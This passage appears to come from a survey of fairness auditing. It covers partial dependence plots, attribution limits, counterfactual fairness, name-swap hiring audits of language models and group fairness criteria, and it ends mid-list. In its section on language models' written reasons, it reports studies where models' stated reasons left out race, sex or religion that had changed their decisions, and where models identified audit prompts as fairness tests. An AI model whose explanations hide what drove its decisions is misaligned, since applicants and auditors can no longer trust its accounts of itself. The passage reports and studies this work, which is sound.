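Auditors also use partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw one for credit records, an auditor would set every applicant's record to "weak" and average the outputs, then do the same with "strong".

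For the lender with opposite rules, the average is 50% both times, because one group gets approved and the other doesn't, so the plot is a flat line. A plot for group would also be flat at 50%. Somebody who trusted the plots would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one would reverse the decision for every applicant.

This is one of several faults that Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, find in these plots. Another is that a plot can only show the effect of an input. If a model doesn't take gender as an input, gender can't be plotted, even if the model discriminates through proxies. If it does take gender, the plot can still miss effects that pass through another variable. Suppose employers have given women fewer chances to gain experience. The plot for gender holds each person's experience fixed, so it leaves out any effect gender has through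 experience.

A plot also depends on the data behind it. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers, of whom 42% applied for a job. The application rate was 23% in one gender group and 63% in the other, so the applicants did not represent the population. Experience grew with age at different rates in the two groups. The chance of an interview rose with age in one group and fell in the other. A single curve for experience did not show these opposite age effects, and Hansen and Loftus recommend drawing separate curves for combinations of attributes.

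They also question the use of any explanation method in a black-box audit, which goes beyond their evidence because they tested only partial dependence plots and related plots and left SHAP to future work. Some of the faults they describe also come from averaging and would not affect an auditor who looked at the queries one by one. For example, two test applications that differ only in credit record would immediately expose the lender with opposite rules.

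### What credit reveals about one applicant

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, or an auditor whether a slightly different age would change someone's score. Both are asking how the output changes when one input changes a little.

A feature's credit is a poor guide to how the score would change if that feature changed. Suppose a model's only input is income, an applicant scores 0.7 and the average score is 0.5. Income must then get a credit of 0.2, but at the applicant's income the score could be rising with income, falling or not changing. The credit measures the gap between the applicant's score and the average, which doesn't determine how the score responds to a small change in income.

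*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if, when a model adds together a separate function of each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

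The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The input varies continuously around the person's value, and some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The range of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with many kinds of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attributions can reliably tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. The specificity of any such test is at most 1 minus its sensitivity, the same as random guessing. If a test always has at least an 80% chance of detecting that an input matters, it also has at least an 80% chance of a false alarm on some model in which the input doesn't matter locally.

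This worst-case result is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. It doesn't apply if the auditor knows that the model is linear, because attributions then identify how each input affects the output. It covers inputs such as income and age, but its proof doesn't cover an input with only two values, such as membership of group 1 or group 2. The result also isn't about gaps between groups.

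The failures also occur in ordinary models. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the credit given to an input has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables of data, some methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs close to the person's did better.

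The researchers also show that an auditor who has decided exactly what to ask can often just query the model. To establish the right answers for their experiments, they made 20 copies of each case, moved one input up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded the outputs. An auditor with black-box access could vary a refused applicant's income in the same way. The results would show how the model actually behaves, but only for that applicant and that range of incomes.

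### Checking explanations from a company

Often the company, rather than the auditor, computes the explanations, and it can make them look fair even when its decisions are not. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders could at least detect explanations that don't match the model.

In this setting, the auditor receives a random sample of people, with the decision on each person and an explanation of it, and can't choose whom to ask about. A local explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to hold there, such as "we refuse applicants with incomes from $30,000 to $35,000 and debts above $10,000". The auditor checks each rule against other people in its region to estimate how often the company's explanations are bad, meaning that they give the wrong decision for more than a chosen share of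 the people they cover.

The check is impossible if the sample contains nobody else in the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of people the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*, where *λ* is the share of the population in the smallest region. They also give a procedure whose required sample grows at about the same rate, so the number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest region.

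An auditor could easily check the original lender's explanation, "we refuse applicants with weak records". It applies to half of all applicants, so a modest sample would soon reveal any exceptions. But if an explanation applies to only one applicant in a million, an auditor with 100,000 cases will probably find nobody else to test it on.

Regions tend to shrink as the number of inputs grows. In one constructed example, an explanation based on a straight-line boundary must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or cover at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion. The data in the example lie on three nested spheres. Credit data don't have this structure, so the exact figure won't apply to a bank. The authors expect very small regions in practice for images, but some methods produce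 explanations of ordinary tables that an auditor can check.

The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, because a list of credits doesn't specify a region or a rule. That makes it harder to define what a wrong SHAP explanation would be. An explanation that passes the check may still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify complex models, and that somebody with more access has to do it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in their survey of the field, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, stating that explanations computed after a model is built cannot certify fairness at all.

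### What a developer can learn from attributions

A developer who wants to fix a model is in a much better position than an outside auditor, because the developer has the model and the data, has no reason to deceive themselves, and can test any hypothesis drawn from the attributions.

When a model has hundreds of inputs, the main difficulty is knowing which ones to examine. Conditional attributions can help because they spread credit across correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues think this may be desirable for detecting whether a model relies on a protected class indirectly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly notes that crediting inputs with no direct effect can help diagnose an undesirable proxy, as in redlining. Interventional attributions can then show which of the correlated inputs the model uses.

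In the Adult experiment, the attributions would point a developer to two inputs, marital status and relationship. To test whether these account for most of the gap between men and women, the developer could retrain the model without them and measure the gap and the accuracy again. If the gap barely changed, either the two inputs didn't account for most of it or the retrained model was relying on another proxy for sex. The attributions would save the developer from trying every input in turn, but the conclusion would rest on the new measurements.

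The developer needs to explain the model used in the product. *FairLint-DL* instead trains its own neural network on the developer's data, so a bias it finds may not exist in the product's model.

### Reasons that language models write

A large language model can read a loan application or a résumé, make a decision and write out its reasons in plain English. These reasons are another output of the model and may leave out something that affected the decision, even though they look more like an explanation than a list of feature attributions does.

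*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers asked it to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never sex.

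They then used 30 questions designed to elicit social bias to compare the factors that influenced three models' answers with the factors the models' explanations cited. Some explanations omitted an influence that had made the model more cautious rather than more prejudiced. When asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, the models nearly always declined to choose, and the two OpenAI models' explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, those two models often chose one of the men, although the question was just as ambiguous.

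Later models trained to reason at length before answering have the same problem. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex had reversed the hiring decision. None of the reasoning acknowledged race or sex as a factor. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without working through the steps. Screening a résumé isn't such a problem, since a plausible reason is available for almost any decision.

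The broadest evidence comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Software generated pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or how formally they wrote. The software flagged a factor if changing it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited that factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

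In loan decisions, the applicant's sex met both conditions in five of the seven models. The shifts were small, from 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and favoured women. Religion met both conditions in Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often but cited religion in only 12.4% of the reversed decisions. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious concern in the one it refused and acceptable in the one it approved.

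These figures are somewhat uncertain. One language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than intended. Another judged whether the reasons cited a factor, and it agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that an unmentioned factor isn't necessarily an unfair one. But Karvonen and Marks, using a different method, also found that models leave race and sex out of their reasons when these affect decisions.

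Bias in a model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of bias in its answers, since a model can bring up a stereotype and then answer fairly. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases.

Searching a model's stated reasons for words like "race" or "woman" would therefore be a poor audit, since it could miss bias and also flag bias that isn't there. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions it sometimes dismissed such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", yet it approved women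 2.1 percentage points more often than men with matching applications.

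## Counterfactual tests: would the decision change for another group?

To test whether a refused applicant would have been approved if they belonged to the other group, an auditor must first decide what to change about the applicant.

An auditor can change the group recorded in the data and leave everything else the same. If the applicant's group isn't recorded, the auditor can change a signal of it, such as the name on the application. Either test requires only black-box access to the model. The auditor can also consider a much larger change, in which the person had belonged to the other group all along, with whatever schools, neighbours and employers that would have brought. Nobody can observe that alternative life, so any conclusion about it depends on assumptions about causes.

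People often confuse the effect of changing the group shown on a résumé with the effect of having lived as a member of another group. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of matched résumés as a realisation of "counterfactual fairness", a definition that concerns the second effect. Changing "Mr" to "Ms" on a résumé leaves the candidate's degree and past jobs as they were, but growing up as a woman might have changed them.

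### Matched applications

Researchers used name swaps to test employers long before they used them to test software. In a correspondence experiment, they send employers equally strong fictitious applications under different names and compare how many get a reply. Bertrand and Mullainathan published one such study, set in Boston and Chicago, in 2004. Applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Later, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 2.1 points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread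 and had changed little over time.

Studies that send employers résumés under different names mostly compare averages, because an employer who received the same résumé twice would probably notice. A model that processes each application separately can't detect the duplicate, so an auditor can submit both versions of every application and see exactly which decisions change.

Suppose the auditor submits *n* pairs. Only the White-named candidate gets a callback in *b* pairs, and only the Black-named candidate does in *c* pairs. The net gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the share of decisions that changed is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, on 24,024 pairs, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The net gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, but the decision changed in 5.8% of pairs.

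McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether such a gap could be due to chance. If names made no difference, the disagreements should split about evenly. The test statistic, (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), is 186 here, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

An auditor should report both the net gap and the share of pairs in which the decision changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net gap. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the decision changed in 15% of pairs, but the net gap was only 3 points.

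Some decisions that change after an edit might have changed without one. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that language models can answer the same question differently when asked again. They cite a test of a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated, identical requests. An auditor should therefore submit some applications twice with no edit and use the result as a baseline. Changes unrelated to names occur in both directions, so they inflate the share of decisions that changed but, on average, not the net gap.

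### If the applicant had always belonged to the other group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the question about a different life into a definition. It needs a causal model, which consists of the observed variables, some background factors *U* that nobody observes, and an equation that produces each observed variable from its causes. Let *A* be a person's group, *X* the other observed facts about them and *Ŷ* the model's decision. Write *Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) for the decision the person would get if their group were set to *a* and everything that group affects changed accordingly. The model is counterfactually fair if

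P( *Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a* ) = P( *Ŷ*(*A* ← *a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a* )

for every decision *y* and every other group *a′*. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same real person. Only the imagined group differs.

Take the postcode lender, which approves everyone in the north of the city and nobody in the south. Suppose that landlords turn away members of group 2, so group affects postcode and postcode affects the decision:

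group → postcode → decision

A simple causal model fits the lender's records, in which 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 live in the north. In this model, 10% of people would live in the north whatever their group, 10% would live in the south whatever their group, and the other 80% would live in the north if they belonged to group 1 and in the south if they belonged to group 2. Now consider a woman in group 2 who lives in the south and has just been turned down. Kusner and colleagues use three steps:

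1. *Abduction.* Infer her background factors from what is known about her. She can't be one of the people who would always live in the north. That leaves 90% of people, and 80 of those 90 live wherever their group leads them, so the chance that she is one of them is 8/9.
2. *Action.* Set her group to 1 and leave her background factors alone.
3. *Prediction.* Work out what follows. With probability 8/9 she would live in the north, and the lender would approve her.

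Her chance of approval is 0% in the actual world and 89% in the imagined one, so the lender is not counterfactually fair. It would still pass a flip test, because the model uses only the postcode and changing the group in her file does not change the decision.

A model can also fail a flip test and still be counterfactually fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's taste for red is *X* = *U* + *A*, where *U* is aggressiveness and *A* is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. An insurer that sets prices by *X* overcharges that race. To charge for aggressiveness alone, it has to use race and set prices by *X* − *A*. These prices fail a flip test, because changing *A* on the form while the car stays the same changes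 the price. But they are counterfactually fair, because if the driver had belonged to the other race all along, *X* would have changed by the same amount as *A* and the price would have been the same.

The result depends on the causal model, and an auditor can't tell from the records which model is right. If the groups were religions that people adopt from the district where they grew up, postcode would affect group rather than the other way round. The woman in the south would still live there if she had a different religion, so the same lender with the same records would be counterfactually fair.

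*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to requiring equal selection rates. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva argues that equal selection rates describe groups and involve no causes, whereas counterfactual fairness compares the decision a person gets with the one the same person would have got in another group. The lender that approves strong records in group 1 and weak records in group 2 has equal selection rates, at 56% of each group. But if belonging to group 2 weakened the records of 12% of people and left everyone else's alone, which would fit the data, 88% of people would get the opposite decision in the other group.

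### Deciding which paths are acceptable

Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only inputs that group membership does not affect. A lender may have very few such inputs, because group membership can affect income, work and credit history. Path-specific versions of the definition relax it by allowing group membership to affect the decision through some routes but not others.

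Suppose an applicant's group affects both their postcode and their income, and the lender uses both. An auditor who accepts income as a reason for the decision but objects to postcode would imagine a group 2 applicant with their actual income and the postcode they would have had in group 1. If the decision changes, group is affecting it through postcode.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied this idea to models that score résumés from 0 to 100. They generated 60,884 résumés whose mix of sex, race, education and experience follows US population statistics, and split the total effect of a protected attribute into three parts:

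total effect = direct effect + effect through education and experience + effect through name and address

One résumé audit treats education and experience as potentially legitimate business reasons, and name and address as routes for redlining. In 53 of 120 combinations of model, job, résumé format and attribute, both of these routes had a statistically significant effect. In six combinations, the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have missed both.

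The researchers also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé had no photo and didn't state the attribute. A model that isn't given a candidate's sex can respond to it only through something else on the page, so the "direct" effect must include routes that the analysis didn't fully capture. This could happen because the researchers merged categories of some variables to make their estimates more stable. They also note that nobody knows the true bias of these models, so they couldn't check their estimates against it.

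*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a simpler method. The auditor divides the inputs into "merit" features and protected proxies, sets all the proxies to the advantaged group's values, and scores each person again. This takes only two queries per person and no causal model. But in Barach's tests, correcting the decisions that changed did not raise the impact ratio to four-fifths, because the merit features were correlated with group. The result depends heavily on which inputs the auditor classifies as merit features and which as proxies.

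The choice of which paths are acceptable can't be calculated. Yu and colleagues call it a normative question and warn that the answer may vary by country and industry. The auditor should follow the law where it covers an input. Otherwise, somebody accountable for the decisions, such as the lender's management or its regulator, should choose the acceptable paths and defend the choice publicly, because the people affected can't object to a choice the auditor makes privately.

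### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, and Lily Hu, a philosopher, object to the way these tests treat race and sex. An auditor who draws an arrow from group to postcode in a causal diagram assumes that the two are separate and that changing the group would change the postcode. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu argue that race and sex are social categories partly made up of other traits.

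The right to sell a house is part of what it means to own it, not an effect of owning it. If living with segregation is similarly part of what it means to be Black in an American city, then "the same person, but White, with everything else unchanged" doesn't describe anybody.

The objection also applies to matched résumés. Suppose a man and a woman each have a two-year gap between jobs. The gap may be evidence of different things, since women more often leave work to raise children. An auditor who calls the résumés equally good has already decided how an employer ought to read the gap. On this view, discrimination means treating people in a way that is wrong given what their category involves, and an experiment can't determine which treatment is wrong. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that people have to choose which imagined worlds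 count, and what makes one of them close to the real world, before they can apply counterfactual fairness.

Auditors can avoid part of the problem by claiming only to measure how a model responds to signals of race, such as a name. A recruiter or a model observes only these signals, never race itself, and an auditor can change a name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, checked that their signals worked by prompting the models to identify each candidate's race and sex. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

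Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that apparent race effects are better understood as responses to particular signals. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. An auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of the bias from the one most signals supported in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. Names also carry other information, including class, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes, so a response to a name isn't necessarily a response to race.

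When a test asks how a person's whole life would have differed, the best available reply to this objection is to publish the test's causal assumptions. An auditor could report that the postcode lender fails if group affects where people live and passes if it doesn't. Readers could then debate that assumption using evidence about housing. This doesn't refute Kohler-Hausmann and Hu, who would still reject the causal arrow from group to postcode, but it lets them point to the exact assumption they dispute. Their objection weakens a name-swap test much less, as long as the auditor doesn't describe the result as the effect of being Black or being a woman.

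### Name swaps in hiring

Language models now screen job applications, and some disputes over their use have reached court. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Their own audit covered 14 models. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for the name, for 6,006 real entry-level job postings and told each model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The table shows results for five of the models. A positive number means that White or male names got more callbacks.

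| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Male minus female, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, although the older generation consists of a single model.

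*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports even smaller differences in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White names and other names was significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap in hiring callbacks was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

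Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial bias to some of the rankings to find out what their method could detect. The method reliably detected shifts of a quarter of a position or more, but not shifts of a tenth of a position. They can therefore rule out large biases in these tasks, but not small ones.

In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in the rates at which language models recommended candidates for interview, favouring Black and female candidates. The gaps nearly disappeared with short prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They came back when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11.

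Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men when they asked models to estimate salaries instead of making interview decisions. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to five mostly older models. Every model estimated higher average pay for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But besides having different names and pronouns, the men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic". The researchers then gave both sexes identical descriptions on 300 résumés. The name, title and pronouns alone significantly raised men's estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

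### Why the audits disagree

These audits disagree partly because they tested different models. Gaebler and colleagues had eight language models rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, and found moderately higher ratings for women and minority candidates. A later version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the cause may be attempts to correct bias against these groups during post-training, when developers adjust the behaviour of a model already trained on a huge body of text. This would explain why the direction of the difference changed after GPT-3.5, but none of these audits tested the explanation directly.

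Different kinds of software can also give very different results. A 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that AI tools favored names associated with White people in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%, as HR Dive reported. Unlike chatbots, those tools ranked résumés by how closely their text matched a job description.

The wording and format of the request also affect the result, in ways that are hard to predict. Three leading models in Karvonen and Marks's study favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and returned when they also had to be highly selective. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little difference.

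Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether their models were responding to the Texas district's diverse student body by replacing the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The pattern stayed the same. These checks rule out two plausible explanations for the bias, but they don't establish its cause.

An artificial test can also fail to measure anything. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time, as they did when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked later what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers had to mix strong and weak applications to get useful rankings, and even then a candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as, or more than, any difference between groups.

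### What a pass establishes

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 applications at random from a lender's records, changes the name on each one and finds that no decision changes. The share of all the lender's decisions that would change, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no changes in 1,000 applications is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that changing the name would change at most 0.3% of decisions, or up to 3,000 in a million applications.

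The bound applies only to applications like the ones in the sample. If the model responded to names only for applicants over 70, who made up 0.2% of the total, the sample would have a 13.5% chance of including none of them. Repeating a few cases many times doesn't solve this problem. Young and Matthews found no significant difference between patients of different races or sexes when four models assessed six cases of acute pain. But with so few cases, they couldn't exclude a difference of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids.

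The bound also covers only the edit the auditor made. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Several models then favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A new prompt, model version or type of decision also needs another test.

Gaebler and colleagues warn that a model which deletes names before scoring would pass every name-swap test, and that this would provide only "limited assurances". When they removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, the impact ratios barely changed. The postcode lender would also pass, however many pairs were tested, because changing an applicant's name doesn't change their postcode.

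## Group fairness criteria and why they conflict

An auditor has to compare the groups' results to find the gaps in approval rates that name-swap tests miss. Each group fairness criterion makes this comparison exact by specifying a rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, and requiring it to be equal in every group.

The invented lender passes one of the best-known criteria and fails two others. Changing its decisions would not fix this, because almost no lender can satisfy all three criteria at once when groups repay at different rates.

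### Five criteria

As before, *A* is an applicant's group and *Ŷ* is the lender's decision, here 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let *Y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Five criteria come up most often:

- *Demographic parity:* P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 2). Do both groups get loans equally often?
- *Equalized odds:* P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 2) for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0. Do both groups get loans equally often among people who would repay, and also among people who would not?
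- *Equal opportunity:* the same equation for *y* = 1 only. Do people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups?
- *Predictive parity:* P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = 2). Do the people who get loans repay equally often in both groups?
- *Calibration within groups:* P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = 2) for every value *s* of the model's score *S*. Does a given score mean the same chance of repayment in both groups?

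The true-positive rate (TPR) is the lender's approval rate among people who would repay. The false-positive rate (FPR) is its approval rate among people who would not repay. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved people who would repay.

The hypothetical lender approves 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 2, so it fails demographic parity. Its true-positive rate is 80% in both groups (480 of 600 and 320 of 400), and its false-positive rate is 20% in both (80 of 400 and 120 of 600), so it satisfies equalized odds and therefore equal opportunity. But 85.7% of the people it approves in group 1 would repay, compared with 72.7% in group 2, so it fails predictive parity.

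It also fails calibration within groups. Across all 2,000 applicants, 80% of those with strong records and 20% of those with weak records would repay, so the lender might use 0.8 and 0.2 as scores. Those scores would understate the chance of repayment in group 1 and overstate it in group 2.

Calibration implies predictive parity when a lender uses only two scores but, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, not when it uses more. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and in both groups 60% of people with the lower score and 90% of people with the higher score repay. The lender approves 400 people in each group. If 300 of those approved in group 1 have the higher score, 82.5% of them will repay. If only 100 of those approved in group 2 have it, 67.5% will repay.

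### Individual fairness

Group criteria compare averages, so a lender can satisfy demographic parity while treating similar people very differently. For example, it could apply opposite rules to two groups and still approve the same share of each.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule about individuals instead, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). For every two people *x* and *y*, the model must satisfy

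*D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, *Mx* gives the probabilities that the model approves or refuses *x*, and *D* measures how far apart these probabilities are for the two people. If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the rule, so the developer looks for the model with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

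The result depends on *d*, which the definition takes as given. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have strong records. If *d* is based on credit records, the two are identical and must have the same chance of a loan. If *d* is based on chances of repayment, theirs differ by 0.13, and the lender may favour the applicant from group 1. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) notes that people have to define similarity for each context and that their definitions may introduce bias. An auditor can't run the test until people agree on a measure. For group criteria, the auditor needs only each person's group, the decision and, for all but demographic parity, the outcome.

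### An identity that links the rates

The lender fails predictive parity because it satisfies equalized odds. To see why, take a group of *N* applicants with base rate *p*. The lender approves TPR × *p* × *N* people who would repay and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* people who would not. Among the people it approves, the number who would not repay divided by the number who would is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

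[FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [TPR × *p*] = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which rearranges to the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 1 and 2/3 × 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group 2. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds whether the decisions come from a model, a loan officer or a coin flip.

Suppose a lender wants a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups. By the identity, its false-positive rate must be 30% in group 1 (1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) and 13.3% in group 2 (2/3 × 0.25 × 0.8). The lender would approve 480 people who would repay and 120 who would not in group 1, and 320 who would repay and 80 who would not in group 2. An applicant who would not repay would be more than twice as likely to get a loan in group 1 as in group 2.

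The invented lender couldn't reach those numbers with the information it has. If it approves only applicants with strong records, 72.7% of its loans in group 2 are repaid, which is the highest rate it can achieve using credit records. To achieve predictive parity, it would have to lower the repayment rate in group 1. It could lower that rate to 72.7% by also approving 160 randomly chosen group 1 applicants with weak records, but this would raise the group's approval rate to 72% and cut the impact ratio from 0.786 to 0.61.

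The lender could instead aim for demographic parity by approving 500 people in each group, starting with strong records and choosing at random among people with the same record. In group 1, it would approve 500 of the 560 strong records, and on average 429 of those people would repay. In group 2, it would approve all 440 strong records and 60 weak ones, and on average 329 would repay. The true-positive rates would be 71.4% in group 1 and 82.1% in group 2, so people who would repay would be more likely to get a loan in group 2. The lender would still make 1,000 loans, but about 43 fewer would be repaid.

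| Policy (group 1 / group 2) | Approved | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong records | 56% / 44% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 85.7% / 72.7% |
| Hold PPV and TPR at 0.8 | 60% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 30% / 13.3% | 80% / 80% |
| Approve 500 in each group | 50% / 50% | 71.4% / 82.1% | 17.9% / 28.6% | 85.7% / 65.7% |

### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova's theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions. If two groups have different base rates and a decision rule has the same PPV in both, its false-positive and true-positive rates can't both be equal across the groups, with two exceptions. When PPV and TPR are equal across groups, *p*/(1 − *p*) is the only factor in the identity that differs, so the false-positive rates must also differ unless another factor is zero. That happens if PPV is 1, meaning that everyone the lender approves would repay, or if TPR is 0, meaning that the lender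 approves nobody who would repay.

A model can have a PPV of 1 without predicting perfectly. For example, a lender that approved half the people in each group who would repay, and nobody else, would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They consider three conditions:

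- *Calibration within groups*, in a stricter form. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% must have the outcome.
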